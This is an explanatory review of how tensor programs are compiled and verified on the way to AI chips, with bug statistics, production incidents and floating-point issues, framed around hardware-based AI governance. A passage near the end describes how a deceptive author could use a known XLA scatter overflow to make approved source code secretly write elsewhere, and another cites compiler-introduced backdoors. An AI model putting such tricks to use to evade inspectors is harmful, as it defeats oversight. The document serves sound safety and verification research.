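# Verified compilation of tensor programs and the proprietary machine-learning software stack

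## From an approved program to the code that runs

Researchers write AI models as fairly short programs, usually in Python, whose basic objects are large arrays of numbers. Processors can't execute these programs as written, so a tensor compiler first translates the array operations into fast code for a particular chip. Prewritten libraries, further compilers, a driver and firmware then get that code running on the hardware. Verified compilation is the branch of computer science that tries to prove that such translations preserve a program's meaning.

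The subject matters for AI safety because inspection usually happens at the top of this chain. Suppose an inspector reads a training program and approves it because it uses only permitted data and sends its results only to a declared place. The chip runs machine code that the inspector has never seen, and the approval covers that code only if every translation in between preserved these properties. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, described the same problem for safety-critical software. Engineers almost always apply formal methods (mathematical proof and related techniques) to source code, and a compiler bug can invalidate everything they proved.

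### Who asks for guarantees, and what they assume

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) think that testing can never justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes the most ambitious demand, that developers supply a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines the acceptable effects, and a verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider guarantees strong from 8 upward. Ad hoc tests score 1. A sound upper bound on the probability of failure scores 9, as does a formal proof that the probability is zero. A score of 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read.

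One of their examples is a data centre that must keep out unauthorised programs and obey legal caps on computing. The world model in that example includes cryptographically secured hardware, so the hardware is an assumption of the proof.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further and proposes GPUs that run only proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but checking one is easy. A complete checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. People would then need to understand the specification and the checker, but could leave the code and the proof to an AI. The plan requires hardware with its own proof of compliance and operating systems made of proof-carrying code. The paper lists a framework for the hardware among its open challenge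 problems. Dalrymple and colleagues, who take up the idea, want proofs "all the way down to the physical level", because attackers have already broken formally verified systems through physical flaws in the chips they ran on.

In the original form of proof-carrying code, as Leroy defines it, the proof is about the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. If the proof is about the source code instead, users must also trust the compiler. On today's NVIDIA GPUs, the original form would require proofs about a machine language that NVIDIA has largely left undocumented.

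*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) makes a nearer-term proposal that raises the same question. It describes a small auditable processor, attached to an AI chip, that checks whether a workload obeys agreed rules. In one version, the developer declares every operation and data transfer, and the processor compares the declaration with the instructions sent to the chip. This comparison is enough only if the chip follows its instructions. Otherwise, the processor has to recompute a random share of the results.

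### One small program on its way down

Take a program with two operations, a matrix product followed by a softmax. Most language models end this way: the product gives a score to each possible next word, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With inputs X and W, scores Z and result Y,

Z_ij = Σ_k X_ik · W_kj  and  Y_ij = exp(Z_ij) / Σ_l exp(Z_il).

X, W, Z and Y are tensors. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines a tensor as a generalisation of single numbers, vectors and matrices to any number of axes. A tensor's rank is its number of axes, and its shape is the list of their lengths. Let X have shape 128 × 64 and W have shape 64 × 30. Both then have rank 2, and the result has shape 128 × 30.

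In PyTorch, the usual framework, this takes one line of Python. PyTorch can record the line as a computation graph, in which the nodes are operations and the edges are the tensors passed between them. The graph is written in an intermediate representation, a language that a compiler uses internally between the source program and the machine code. Lowering a program means translating it into a representation closer to the hardware. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical sequence, used by Google's compiler for its own TPU chips. The compiler lowers a graph of whole-tensor operations to loops over small blocks of data with explicit memory transfers, and then to bundles of machine instructions.

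While the program is still a graph, the compiler applies graph rewrites, which replace parts of it with others that should compute the same result more efficiently or safely. For softmax, a standard rewrite subtracts the largest score in each row, m_i, before exponentiating. This prevents overflow on a real chip, and in exact arithmetic it leaves the result unchanged because the factor exp(−m_i) cancels between numerator and denominator. XLA, Google's tensor compiler, applies hundreds of rewrite rules in its algebraic simplifier. Arora and colleagues found that XLA's developers relied on unit tests for these rules and kept some rules narrow for fear of introducing bugs.

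The compiler next fuses operations. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU and carries out one operation or several fused ones. With two kernels, the first would write all of Z to slow off-chip memory and the second would read it back; a fused kernel keeps Z on the chip. To do so, it works in blocks of fixed size, and a block 32 columns wide is a natural choice for a matrix with 30 columns. The two extra columns hold zeros. Unless the compiler masks them out, each adds exp(0 − m_i) to row i's denominator, and the kernel runs without crashing but returns plausible probabilities that add up to slightly less than one.

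This example is invented, but Cano and colleagues trace real miscompilations (compiled code that runs but does not do what the source program specifies) to similar causes, including off-by-one bounds in block calculations and reads from uninitialised padding. A single wrong index can make a training run costing millions of dollars diverge after weeks. Fusion also makes these errors harder to find, because the intermediate values never reach memory, where ordinary debugging tools could inspect them.

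TorchInductor, the compiler inside PyTorch, typically writes its fused GPU kernels in Triton, an open-source language based on Python. According to NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*, Triton's compiler generates PTX, and NVIDIA is adding a second route through a newer representation. PTX is NVIDIA's documented virtual instruction set, which no chip executes. For kernels written in CUDA C++, NVIDIA explains that its NVCC compiler splits a source file into CPU and GPU parts and turns the GPU part into PTX. For a plain matrix product, the framework often skips these steps and calls a finished kernel from NVIDIA's closed cuBLAS library.

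A closed program called ptxas then translates PTX into SASS, the machine code that the GPU executes. *NVLift* (Wan, Tan and Tian, 2026) describes SASS as "largely undocumented". NVIDIA's fat binaries can hold PTX alongside finished machine code for several chips. If none of the finished code suits the user's GPU, a compiler inside the driver translates the PTX on the user's machine, so the code that runs may not have existed when an inspector examined the program.

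The driver loads the machine code and starts it. According to Mesa's *External Hardware Documentation and Resources*, NVIDIA publishes the source code for the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel, for GPUs of the Turing generation (2018) and later. A GPU System Processor on the chip communicates with the driver. It runs firmware signed by NVIDIA, and Petrie and Aarne report that it can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. The chip can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies this firmware but does not show that it behaves correctly.

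| Stage | Usual component | Supplier | Public source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python program | PyTorch | PyTorch Foundation, originally Meta | Yes |
| Graph, rewrites, fusion | TorchInductor | PyTorch Foundation | Yes |
| Generated kernel | Triton | OpenAI | Yes |
| Prewritten kernel | cuBLAS | NVIDIA | No |
| PTX | Triton's compiler, or NVCC | OpenAI, or NVIDIA | Triton yes, NVCC no; PTX has a public specification |
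| SASS | ptxas, or the compiler in the driver | NVIDIA | No |
| Loading and launch | CUDA driver | NVIDIA | Only the part inside the operating system's kernel |
| Firmware | GPU System Processor firmware | NVIDIA | No |
| Chip | GPU | NVIDIA | No |

### What a translation has to preserve

To say that a translation "keeps the meaning" of a program, one first needs a semantics for each language: a mathematical definition of what its programs do. Leroy writes S ⇓ B when program S can execute with observable behaviour B. A behaviour records whether the program ends, runs for ever or goes wrong, together with its inputs and outputs. For a source program S and compiled code C, semantic preservation then reads

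for all B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B.

Every behaviour of the compiled program is a behaviour of the source program. Requiring the converse would be too strict, because source languages often allow several behaviours and the compiler has to choose among them. If the definition of the matrix product allows the terms of Σ_k to be added in any order, a kernel may use whichever order is fastest, even though rounding makes the last digits differ. The same kernel is wrong if the definition requires a different order.

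Leroy also limits the requirement to source programs that cannot go wrong. Otherwise a compiler could not delete a division whose result the program never uses, because the division might be by zero and deleting it would remove the error.

The formula implies what the inspector needs, that if every behaviour of S satisfies a specification that rules out going wrong, then every behaviour of C satisfies it too. This holds only for properties of observable behaviour. Leroy's definition does not include the number of operations, the running time or the energy used, so a proof that a source program stays under a cap on operations would not carry over to the compiled code unless someone added a count to the behaviours. Proofs for successive compilation steps can also be combined. If the PTX has only behaviours of the kernel, and the kernel has only behaviours of the graph, then the PTX has only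 behaviours of the graph, provided both proofs use the same definition of the kernel's language.

### Testing, validating and proving

Three kinds of evidence can support the claim that a translation preserved the program's meaning. They differ in how many cases they cover and in their trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold but is not itself checked.

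Testing runs the compiled code on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with those of a slower reference. A passed test covers only those inputs, that shape and that chip. No number of tests on matrices with 32 columns would catch the padding bug above. Relying on tests also means trusting the reference, the tolerance allowed for rounding, and the assumption that untested cases resemble tested ones. At Google, Cano and colleagues count more than 40,000 unit tests for XLA, which expand into nearly 200,000 cases and well over a million executions per pass. Silent miscompilations still escape, because fusions, block sizes and memory settings combine in too many ways to test, and because some errors appear only in long training runs that are too expensive to repeat as tests.

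Unlike a proof, testing runs the real machine code on the real chip, including the closed parts. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes Axon, which translates a small Fortran-like language into ARM assembly. A coding agent wrote both the compiler and its proofs in 34 days. A test revealed that Axon was storing values in a register that macOS reserves. The formal model of the machine described the hardware but not the operating system's rules, so a proof could easily have missed the bug.

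The other two methods depend on tools for formal reasoning. An SMT solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, takes a logical formula about numbers, arrays and functions and searches for values that make it true. To compare the fused kernel with the original graph, the solver searches for an X, a W and a position i, j at which the two outputs differ. Any values it finds are a counterexample, and if it establishes that none exist, the two agree. It may also fail to reach an answer, often because the formula multiplies unknown sizes together. With a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or an AI supplies the argument and the software checks each step. Proof assistants can handle statements that are far too hard for a solver, but the work takes much longer. The part of the software that does the checking can be small.

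Translation validation checks each of a compiler's outputs instead of the compiler itself. After every compilation, a validator compares S with C, and engineers use C only if the validator confirms preservation. No program can decide this question in every case, so a sound validator must reject C whenever it cannot establish preservation, which means it rejects some correct code. Each guarantee covers only one pair of programs. The trusted computing base no longer includes the compiler, but it still includes the validator, its solver and the definitions of both languages. Bounded validators give a weaker guarantee because they follow loops only up to a limit. *ForTress* (2026) reports that a bounded validator for LLVM, the compiler framework used for much of the industry's software, found numerous miscompilations.

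Proving the validator correct removes it from the list as well. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler combined with a verified validator gives as strong a guarantee as a verified compiler, provided that a failed validation always produces an error. If an optimisation fails validation, the compiler can instead fall back on the unoptimised code, as Axon does. One of Axon's optimisations wrongly assumed that a variable set to a constant inside a loop keeps that value throughout. The checker rejected the optimisation for loops that set several constants and accepted it for the rest, where it was harmless.

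A verified compiler comes with a machine-checked proof, completed once, that for every program it accepts, the code it produces preserves the program's meaning. CompCert, Leroy's compiler for C, is the best-known example. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy this condition, so Rinard added a theorem that the Axon compiler always produces code for well-formed programs.

The list of components that must be trusted is shorter but still considerable. For Axon, Rinard lists the definition of the source language (about 200 lines), the model of the ARM instructions (500), the parser (650) and the program that prints the assembly text (580), and then Lean, the assembler, the linker, the operating system and the hardware. The ARM model has a known inaccuracy in that it treats a fused multiply-add as two operations that each round, whereas the chip rounds once. Since matrix products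 consist almost entirely of multiply-adds, a similar shortcut in a tensor compiler would make its theorem slightly false for nearly every machine-learning model. Engineers can test such definitions. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes an executable version of Axon's ARM model and a proof that it agrees with the original.

A formal definition of the hardware is often missing for AI chips. Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators*, observe that most efforts to verify machine-learning compilers do not extend to a formal hardware semantics. Their own work does, for several operations on two open-source accelerators whose formal definitions were available, but the solver could complete the proof only with a person guiding it and with concrete numbers in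 place of general sizes. For NVIDIA's chips, academics have had to write the definitions themselves. Valpey, Carleton and colleagues (2024), in *The ROCetta Project*, are building a formal semantics for PTX, and have produced one for the SASS of Pascal, an architecture from 2016, with fragments for two others.

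## How often tensor compilers produce wrong code

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Compiler Bugs* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic count of tensor-compiler bugs. It analysed 603 bugs in three open-source compilers, Apache's TVM, Facebook's Glow and Intel's nGraph. According to Shen's project repository, *DLCstudy*, the team examined 1,361 bug-fixing pull requests (code changes submitted to a project) from a 15-month period and identified 318 bugs in TVM, 145 in Glow and 140 in nGraph. They labelled each bug with its symptom, its root cause and the stage of compilation where it occurred.

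The survey *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) reports that crashes were the most common symptom of compiler bugs, followed by wrong code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 151 bugs that led to wrong outputs, or 26.3% of its total of 575. The most error-prone stage was the optimisation of high-level intermediate representations, where compilers apply graph rewrites. *Fuzzing Deep Learning Compilers with HirGen* (2022) attributes 44.92% of bugs to this stage. Nearly a fifth of the bugs involved types, especially tensor types.

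A second study from the same year found a much lower share of wrong outputs. In *An Empirical Study on Common Bugs in Deep Learning Compilers*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2021) read 2,717 closed reports from the issue trackers of five compilers, the same three plus PlaidML and Tensor Comprehensions. Only 17.6% to 31.6% of each compiler's reports described actual bugs, about 670 in total. Most of the others were usage questions, feature requests or developers' own notes. Crashes and exceptions made up 35.3% (nGraph) to 47.8% (TVM) of the bugs. Wrong outputs made up 5.6% (PlaidML) to 19.4% (Tensor Comprehensions), or roughly 12% overall. Even this figure slightly overstates miscompilation, because Du and colleagues count misleading log messages and unoptimised graphs as wrong outputs.

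The gap between a quarter and an eighth probably comes from the choice of records. Users open an issue when something stops them working, such as a failed installation, and some of what they report is their own mistake. *False-Positive Bug Reports in Deep Learning Compilers*, by Huang, Shen and colleagues, attributes many such mistaken reports to incorrect configurations and misunderstandings. Pull requests also include errors that the developers found themselves.

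Both datasets are now old. In a Chinese-language follow-up, *深度学习编译器缺陷实证研究*, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that nGraph is no longer maintained and that TVM's developers merged more than 5,000 changes in about three years. They add 613 newer bugs from TVM, Glow and Huawei's AKG. They also built a tool that tries combinations of compiler settings, which found eight more bugs in TVM.

### Differential fuzzing

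Bug trackers contain only the errors that somebody noticed. To find others, researchers use fuzzing, feeding a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs. A compiler's inputs are programs, so the tester also has to know what each generated program should compute. Differential testing avoids this requirement by running the same program through a second implementation and comparing the results.

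*NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2023) is a widely cited example of such a tool. It first generates a random computation graph, one operation at a time. Most random graphs are invalid because operations restrict the shapes of their inputs. A matrix product, for example, requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. Each operation therefore comes with a short specification of the shapes it accepts and the shape it returns, and an SMT solver picks sizes that satisfy all the specifications at once.

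The next step is to choose weights and inputs for the graph. When Liu and colleagues used PyTorch's default weights, 56.8% of their 20-operation models produced an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as the square root of −1). Correct implementations may treat such values differently, which causes false alarms. Infinities can also hide real bugs. If a model raises a wrong intermediate value to a large power, both versions overflow, and comparing their outputs doesn't reveal the error. NNSmith adjusts the weights and inputs by gradient descent, similar to training, until every intermediate value is finite. For 10-operation models, this succeeds 98% of the time and takes 3.5 milliseconds on average.

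Finally, NNSmith runs the compiled model and compares its outputs with PyTorch's. If they disagree by more than a set tolerance, it compiles the model again without optimisations. If the optimised and unoptimised versions also disagree, the fault must be in the optimiser.

In seven months the tool found 72 new bugs: 40 in TVM, 12 in Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, 10 in NVIDIA's TensorRT and 10 in PyTorch's model exporter. Fifty-five caused crashes and 17 produced wrong results. The method needs no source code, so it also works on closed-source programs such as TensorRT and ptxas.

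One of the wrong results came from TVM's simplification of integer arithmetic. The compiler replaced

⌊(x mod y) / i⌋ × i mod z  with  (x mod y) mod z,

as if dividing by i and multiplying by i cancelled out. They don't, because the division rounds down. With x = 7, y = 10, i = 4 and z = 10, the original gives 4 and the replacement gives 7.

Rounding in floating-point arithmetic makes some disagreements hard to judge. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid, whose values approach 1 for large inputs, followed by a floor operation, which rounds down to a whole number. If the reference computes a value just below 1 and the optimised code computes exactly 1, the floor operation returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Liu and colleagues treat such cases as false alarms and reduce them by filtering out known patterns and setting a high tolerance. A high tolerance also lets small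 but genuine errors pass.

### PyTorch's compiler

More recent fuzzers still find mostly crashes. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes OATest, which generates graphs meant to trigger particular optimisations. Developers confirmed 42 of the bugs it found, of which 36 were crashes and six were inconsistent results. Faulty logic in compiler code caused 26 of the 42.

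Much of the work in 2026 concerns PyTorch's `torch.compile`, which combines TorchInductor with a front end, TorchDynamo. TorchDynamo analyses a Python program as it runs and extracts the computation graph. This is harder than reading a finished graph from a file, as TVM does, because Python code can modify objects, branch on values or call other libraries between tensor operations.

*Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) classifies 123 bugs in TorchDynamo. The largest group, 57, arose in symbolic execution, in which TorchDynamo steps through the Python code with placeholders instead of real data. Another 24 arose at graph breaks, where TorchDynamo cannot capture an operation and returns control to Python. Mishandled side effects accounted for 23, and the remaining 19 involved guards, the conditions under which PyTorch may reuse compiled code. Of the 123 bugs, 88 caused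 crashes.

Li and colleagues studied all of `torch.compile` and found a different mix of bugs among those that PyTorch's developers considered most serious. In the year to April 2025, 138 of the 296 PyTorch issues labeled high-priority concerned the compiler. The compiled model returned wrong outputs in 57 of those 138, and the program crashed in 58. One of the wrong-output bugs kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training.

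They then traced the causes of 116 confirmed wrong-output bugs from a two-year period. About 38% arose in translating and optimising individual operations, 34% in memory management and 20% in building the graph. The most common single type, at 21.6%, involved in-place operations, which overwrite a tensor instead of creating a new one. For example, suppose b is a view of the first row of a, so the two share memory. If a program adds 1 to a in place and then reads b, it should see the new values. If the compiler fails to account for the shared memory, the program may get the old ones.

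Five of the 116 bugs came from wrongly reusing compiled code. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) is about errors of this type, in which a result depends on what the program did in earlier calls. Testers and inspectors can't detect these errors by running a model once in a fresh process.

Li and colleagues ran five existing fuzzers on a benchmark of correctness bugs that PyTorch users had run into, and together they detected 33.8% of the bugs. The fuzzers found none of the graph-construction bugs, which usually depend on ordinary Python code that the fuzzers never generate. The team's tool, AlignGuard, has a language model modify existing tests to resemble past bugs. It found 23 new bugs. The PyTorch team confirmed or fixed all of them, and 14 were labeled high-priority.

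In October 2026, *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* presented Reprise, a fuzzer that avoids known bugs. It found 25 new bugs in TVM, PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, 10 of them miscompilations. The maintainers fixed seven of the 25, acknowledged another 12 and declined to fix one. Most of the bugs were in code that optimises or lowers a program for particular hardware. Six of the eight TVM bugs came from scheduling work on the GPU or generating CUDA code.

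In one of the PyTorch bugs, the program applies softmax to a tensor, adds up each row and takes the floor of the sum. In exact arithmetic every row of a softmax adds up to 1, so `torch.compile` replaces the sum with the constant 1.0. But floating-point rounding may make the sum 0.99999994, in which case the original program returns 0 and the compiled one returns 1. Liu and colleagues filter out nearly the same pattern as a false alarm, so the two teams would count it differently.

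The rewrite could also make a sensible check useless. An engineer might try to catch padding errors like the one in the 30-column softmax by adding a line that sums each row and compares the total with 1. If `torch.compile` compiles that line together with the softmax, the rewrite replaces the sum with the constant 1.0, and the check passes whatever the kernel returned.

### Google's search for bugs in XLA

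Academic groups usually test compilers with small artificial models, but Cano and colleagues had access to the programs that Google runs on its TPUs. In a sample of about 200,000 production graphs, more than 40% had over 10,000 nodes, even with each fused kernel counted as a single node. XLA's many existing tests kept missing silent errors, so the team developed three more ways to look for them.

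They began with a generator of small random programs, much like the academic fuzzers. It tested newly written compiler passes well, but its programs seldom resembled real models.

The second method used autotuning. To find the fastest version of a kernel, Google's autotuner compiles it many times with different block sizes and times each version on a TPU. The team added a comparison of the outputs. Every version should return the same result as the default one, within a numerical tolerance, so a mismatch points to a compiler bug. The programs come from production and the autotuner already runs them, so the check adds little computation. It can't detect an error that every version shares.

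Finally, they use swarms of AI agents to look for bugs in the compiler. A lead agent starts others, which read the source code of individual passes and write fuzzers aimed at likely weak points. Most tests run on simulators, and the agents use real TPUs only to confirm a bug. Other agents check that the test program is valid. For instance, XLA requires a sum to start from zero, so a program that starts from another number may give different results even if the compiler is correct. If an agent finds a bug by feeding instructions directly to a low-level pass, it must also produce an ordinary program that triggers the same bug.

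Once a bug is confirmed, agents write a short repair and a test that fails without it. A separate group of agents then looks for faults in the repair before a person sees it, and nothing enters the compiler without a maintainer's approval. Without guidance, the agents mostly reported crashes, which are easy to recognise but often unimportant, so Cano and colleagues directed them towards silent errors.

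By November 2026, the three methods had led to fixes for more than 142 bugs, and 103 more fixes were under way. The vast majority of the fixed bugs were silent numerical errors. The fixes from the automated searches break down as follows.

| Part of the compiler | Share of defects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level code generation for the main TPU cores | 43% | Wrong masks when storing data; loops that mishandle a block they visit twice |
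| Graph simplification and rewrites | 25% | Overflowing indices; wrong loop counts |
| Rewrites that change or emulate number formats | 14% | Lost signs; omitted conversions; division by zero in emulated 64-bit integers |
| Lowering for SparseCore, a separate processor on some TPUs | 10% | Data packed in the wrong order; synchronisation faults |
| Lowering of custom kernels | 8% | Duplicated transpositions; mismatched data layouts |

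Researchers have found graph rewrites the easiest part of a tensor compiler to verify, but most of the defects in the table would remain even if every graph rewrite in XLA were correct. The 2021 study of TVM, Glow and nGraph found a much larger share of bugs in the high-level stages. This may be because the compilers differ, or because Google's agents could read and test the low-level passes directly.

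### How a write to one position changes another

One of the bugs that the agents found came from an ordinary mistake. A program has an array x of 300 numbers and writes a new value to position 5, storing the index 5 as an 8-bit integer to save space. This is an example of a scatter operation. TPUs work fastest on whole vectors, so XLA rewrites the scatter as a comparison. It creates a list of the positions 0, 1, 2, …, 299, compares each with 5, and writes the new value where they are equal.

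XLA gave the list of positions the same number format as the index. A signed 8-bit integer can only hold values from −128 to 127, after which it wraps around. Position 128 becomes −128, 256 becomes 0 and 261 becomes 5. The comparison therefore succeeds twice, and the program overwrites x[261] as well as x[5].

A test could easily miss the error because it depends on both the array's size and the position written. In an array of 300 elements, a write to any position from 0 to 43 also changes the element 256 positions later. A write to any position from 44 to 127 changes only the intended element, because the array ends before the position 256 places later. In an array of 256 elements or fewer, none of these writes changes a second element. The agent's repair converts the index to a 32-bit integer before the comparison.

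A proof from the source code that the program changes only x[5] would be correct, but it would not hold for the code on the chip.

Another bug affected top-k, the operation that finds the k largest values and their positions. To sort a column of 1,024 numbers in parallel, XLA distributes them over 128 lanes with eight numbers each. Slot m of lane l holds the number from position 128m + l, but the compiler computed the position as m + 8l. For slot 3 of lane 5, the compiled program returned 43 instead of 389.

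A third error was in an algebraic rewrite. The running total of a constant c is c, 2c, 3c and so on, so XLA can compute it with one multiplication. The faulty case involved a program that converted 1.75 to an integer, which drops the fraction, and then converted it back before adding. The rewrite compared only the first and last number formats and ignored the integer conversion between them, so the program returned 1.75, 3.5, 5.25, 7 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4. In another case, a fused kernel skipped two conversions that were still in the optimised graph.

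### Failures in production

Two of the bugs reached Google's customers. In the first, a compiler update fused a convolution with a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one. The fused kernel visited the same block of results more than once, and it should have stored a partial sum on the first visit and added to that sum on later visits. XLA normally records which blocks the kernel has visited, but to save a few bytes it left out the record when one particular loop ran only once. A different loop ran twice and returned to the same block, so the kernel overwrote the first partial sum. If the two partial sums were 3 and 4, it would have stored 4 instead of 7. A customer's evaluation metrics fell by a factor of 100. The autotuning check had flagged the bug a few days earlier, but the fix was not ready in time.

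The second failure also came from the handling of partial results. The kernel packed several pieces of data together and should have reset its running total at the start of each piece, but did so only for the first. A customer's nearest-neighbour search, which looks for the stored items most similar to a query, lost about 30% of its top results without any error message. A fuzzer had already found the bug, and the team had prioritised it because of the first incident. They were working on a fix when the customer reported the problem, and the fix restored more than 99% of the top 1,000 results.

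Anthropic ran into a different XLA bug in August 2025 and described it the next month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Serving software picks a language model's next token (a word or part of a word) at random from the most probable ones. On TPUs, Anthropic's software used an approximate top-k operation to find those tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation returned completely wrong results.

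In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token. The compiler was running related steps at different numerical precisions, so they produced different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround for the symptom. In late August 2025, they deployed new sampling code that dealt with the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. Removing the workaround exposed the fault in approximate top-k that it had been hiding.

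The bug was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Claude Opus 3 and some requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's standard evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because the models often recover from an isolated bad token. The company reverted the change and later switched to exact top-k, which was slightly less efficient.

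Cano and colleagues had the same difficulty with debugging. If engineers split a fused kernel to look at its intermediate values, the compiler chooses different block sizes and registers, and the bug often disappears. They instead left the kernel whole, paused the TPU core as the kernel started, and read the values from the core's registers step by step.

### What the counts can and cannot measure

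The share of bugs that produce wrong results varies from about an eighth to nearly all, depending on where researchers look.

| Source | Origin of the bugs | Bugs | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues (2021) | Repairs to TVM, Glow and nGraph | 575 with a counted symptom | 151 (26%) |
| Du and colleagues | Issue reports for five compilers | About 670 | About 80 (12%) |
| Liu and colleagues | Fuzzing with NNSmith | 72 | 17 (24%) |
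| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | Fuzzing with OATest | 42 | 6 (14%) |
| *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* | Reports about TorchDynamo | 123 | At most 35 (28%) |
| Li and colleagues | High-priority reports about `torch.compile` | 138 | 57 (41%) |
| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* | Fuzzing with Reprise | 25 | 10 (40%) |
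| Cano and colleagues | Searches steered towards silent errors | More than 142 | The vast majority |

A crash is obvious to users, but they discover a miscompilation only if they compare outputs or wonder why training is going badly. User reports therefore probably understate the share of silent errors. The search at Google favored silent errors by design, so its results can't show how common they are among all of XLA's bugs.

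Even within a single project, the share of bugs that produce wrong outputs depends on which issues are counted. Li and colleagues filtered two years of closed PyTorch issues and found 1,582 that discussed a bug in `torch.compile`, of which 253 (16%) concerned wrong outputs. Among high-priority issues, the share was 41%. The two figures cover different periods, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that developers consider silent errors more serious than most crashes.

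None of these figures gives an inspector the probability that a given approved program, compiled for a given chip, does something other than what its source specifies. Calculating that would require a count of correct compilations as well as faulty ones. A single bug may affect thousands of models or none. To judge severity, Google's agents insert a check into the faulty part of the compiler and compile a selection of production models to see whether any reach it. This is closer to what an inspector needs, but the answer can change with the next release. Some bugs that the autotuning check found in unusual block sizes later appeared in production.

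The number of repairs is also a poor guide to how many bugs remain. Many repairs may mean that a compiler is unreliable, or that its developers have searched it thoroughly. The 33.8% detection rate for PyTorch is more informative because it was measured on known bugs. At that rate, finding no bugs with those five fuzzers would have been weak evidence that the compiler was correct.

Frequency matters even less if a program's author wants to deceive the inspector. Someone who knows about the scatter bug can deliberately choose an array length and index that trigger it. For example, they can write to position 5 of a 300-element array, and the source code will not mention position 261.

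## What counts as the same program when numbers are rounded

Optimised tensor code almost never produces exactly the same output, bit for bit, as its source program does on the same input, even when the compiler has no bugs. Computers round the result of nearly every arithmetic operation, and an optimising compiler changes which operations they perform and in what order. Anyone who wants to prove that a compiler preserves a program's meaning must therefore first decide how much rounding may change the result.

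### Why the last digits differ

A 32-bit float has 24 significant binary digits. Between 2^26 (about 67 million) and 2^27 (about 134 million), neighbouring floats are therefore 8 apart. The number 10^8 is a multiple of 8, so a float can hold it exactly. But 10^8 + 1 lies between two floats, and the computer rounds it back to 10^8. As a result,

(10^8 + 1) − 10^8 = 0, whereas (10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1.

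Unlike addition of real numbers, floating-point addition is not associative, so grouping the terms differently can change the sum. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different results.

Compilers constantly regroup sums. To add 4,096 products, a GPU kernel may split them into 16 groups of 256, sum the groups in parallel and combine the 16 partial sums. The fastest split depends on the chip and the shapes of the tensors. Rounding can also change when no long sum is regrouped. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compiled a tiny model that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0. TVM worked out the constants in advance and produced 0.1x + 0.2, which is algebraically equivalent but has fewer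 roundings.

Numerical analysts have a standard bound for the error of a sum. Let u be the largest relative error of a single rounding. If a program adds n numbers in any order and nothing overflows, then

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · Σ|x_i|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u).

For 32-bit floats, u = 2^−24, or about 6 × 10^−8. With n = 4,096, the factor γ is about 2.44 × 10^−4, so the error is at most 0.0244% of the sum of the absolute values. Two kernels that add the same numbers in different orders can differ by at most twice that. The actual error is usually much smaller because individual rounding errors partly cancel. If a kernel adds neighbouring numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each number passes through only 12 additions, and the factor falls to about 7 × 10^−7. An optimised kernel can therefore be more accurate than the simple loop it replaces.

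The bound is weak when large terms cancel. For the sum of 10^8, 1 and −10^8, it allows an error of about 24, so 0 and 1 are both acceptable answers. It also fails for long sums in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, because u is 2^−8 and (n − 1)u is about 16. This is one reason AI chips usually multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32 bits.

### Four standards

Bitwise equality requires the compiled program's output to have exactly the same bits as the source program's output for every input. With a proof of this, an inspector can apply everything known about the source's outputs to the compiled code, including the results of earlier tests. The proof does not show whether the source was accurate. The main drawback of requiring bitwise equality is that it rules out most regrouping of operations, and therefore much of the speed that people want from a tensor compiler. Chen and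 colleagues consider equal outputs for every input nearly impossible for optimised models.

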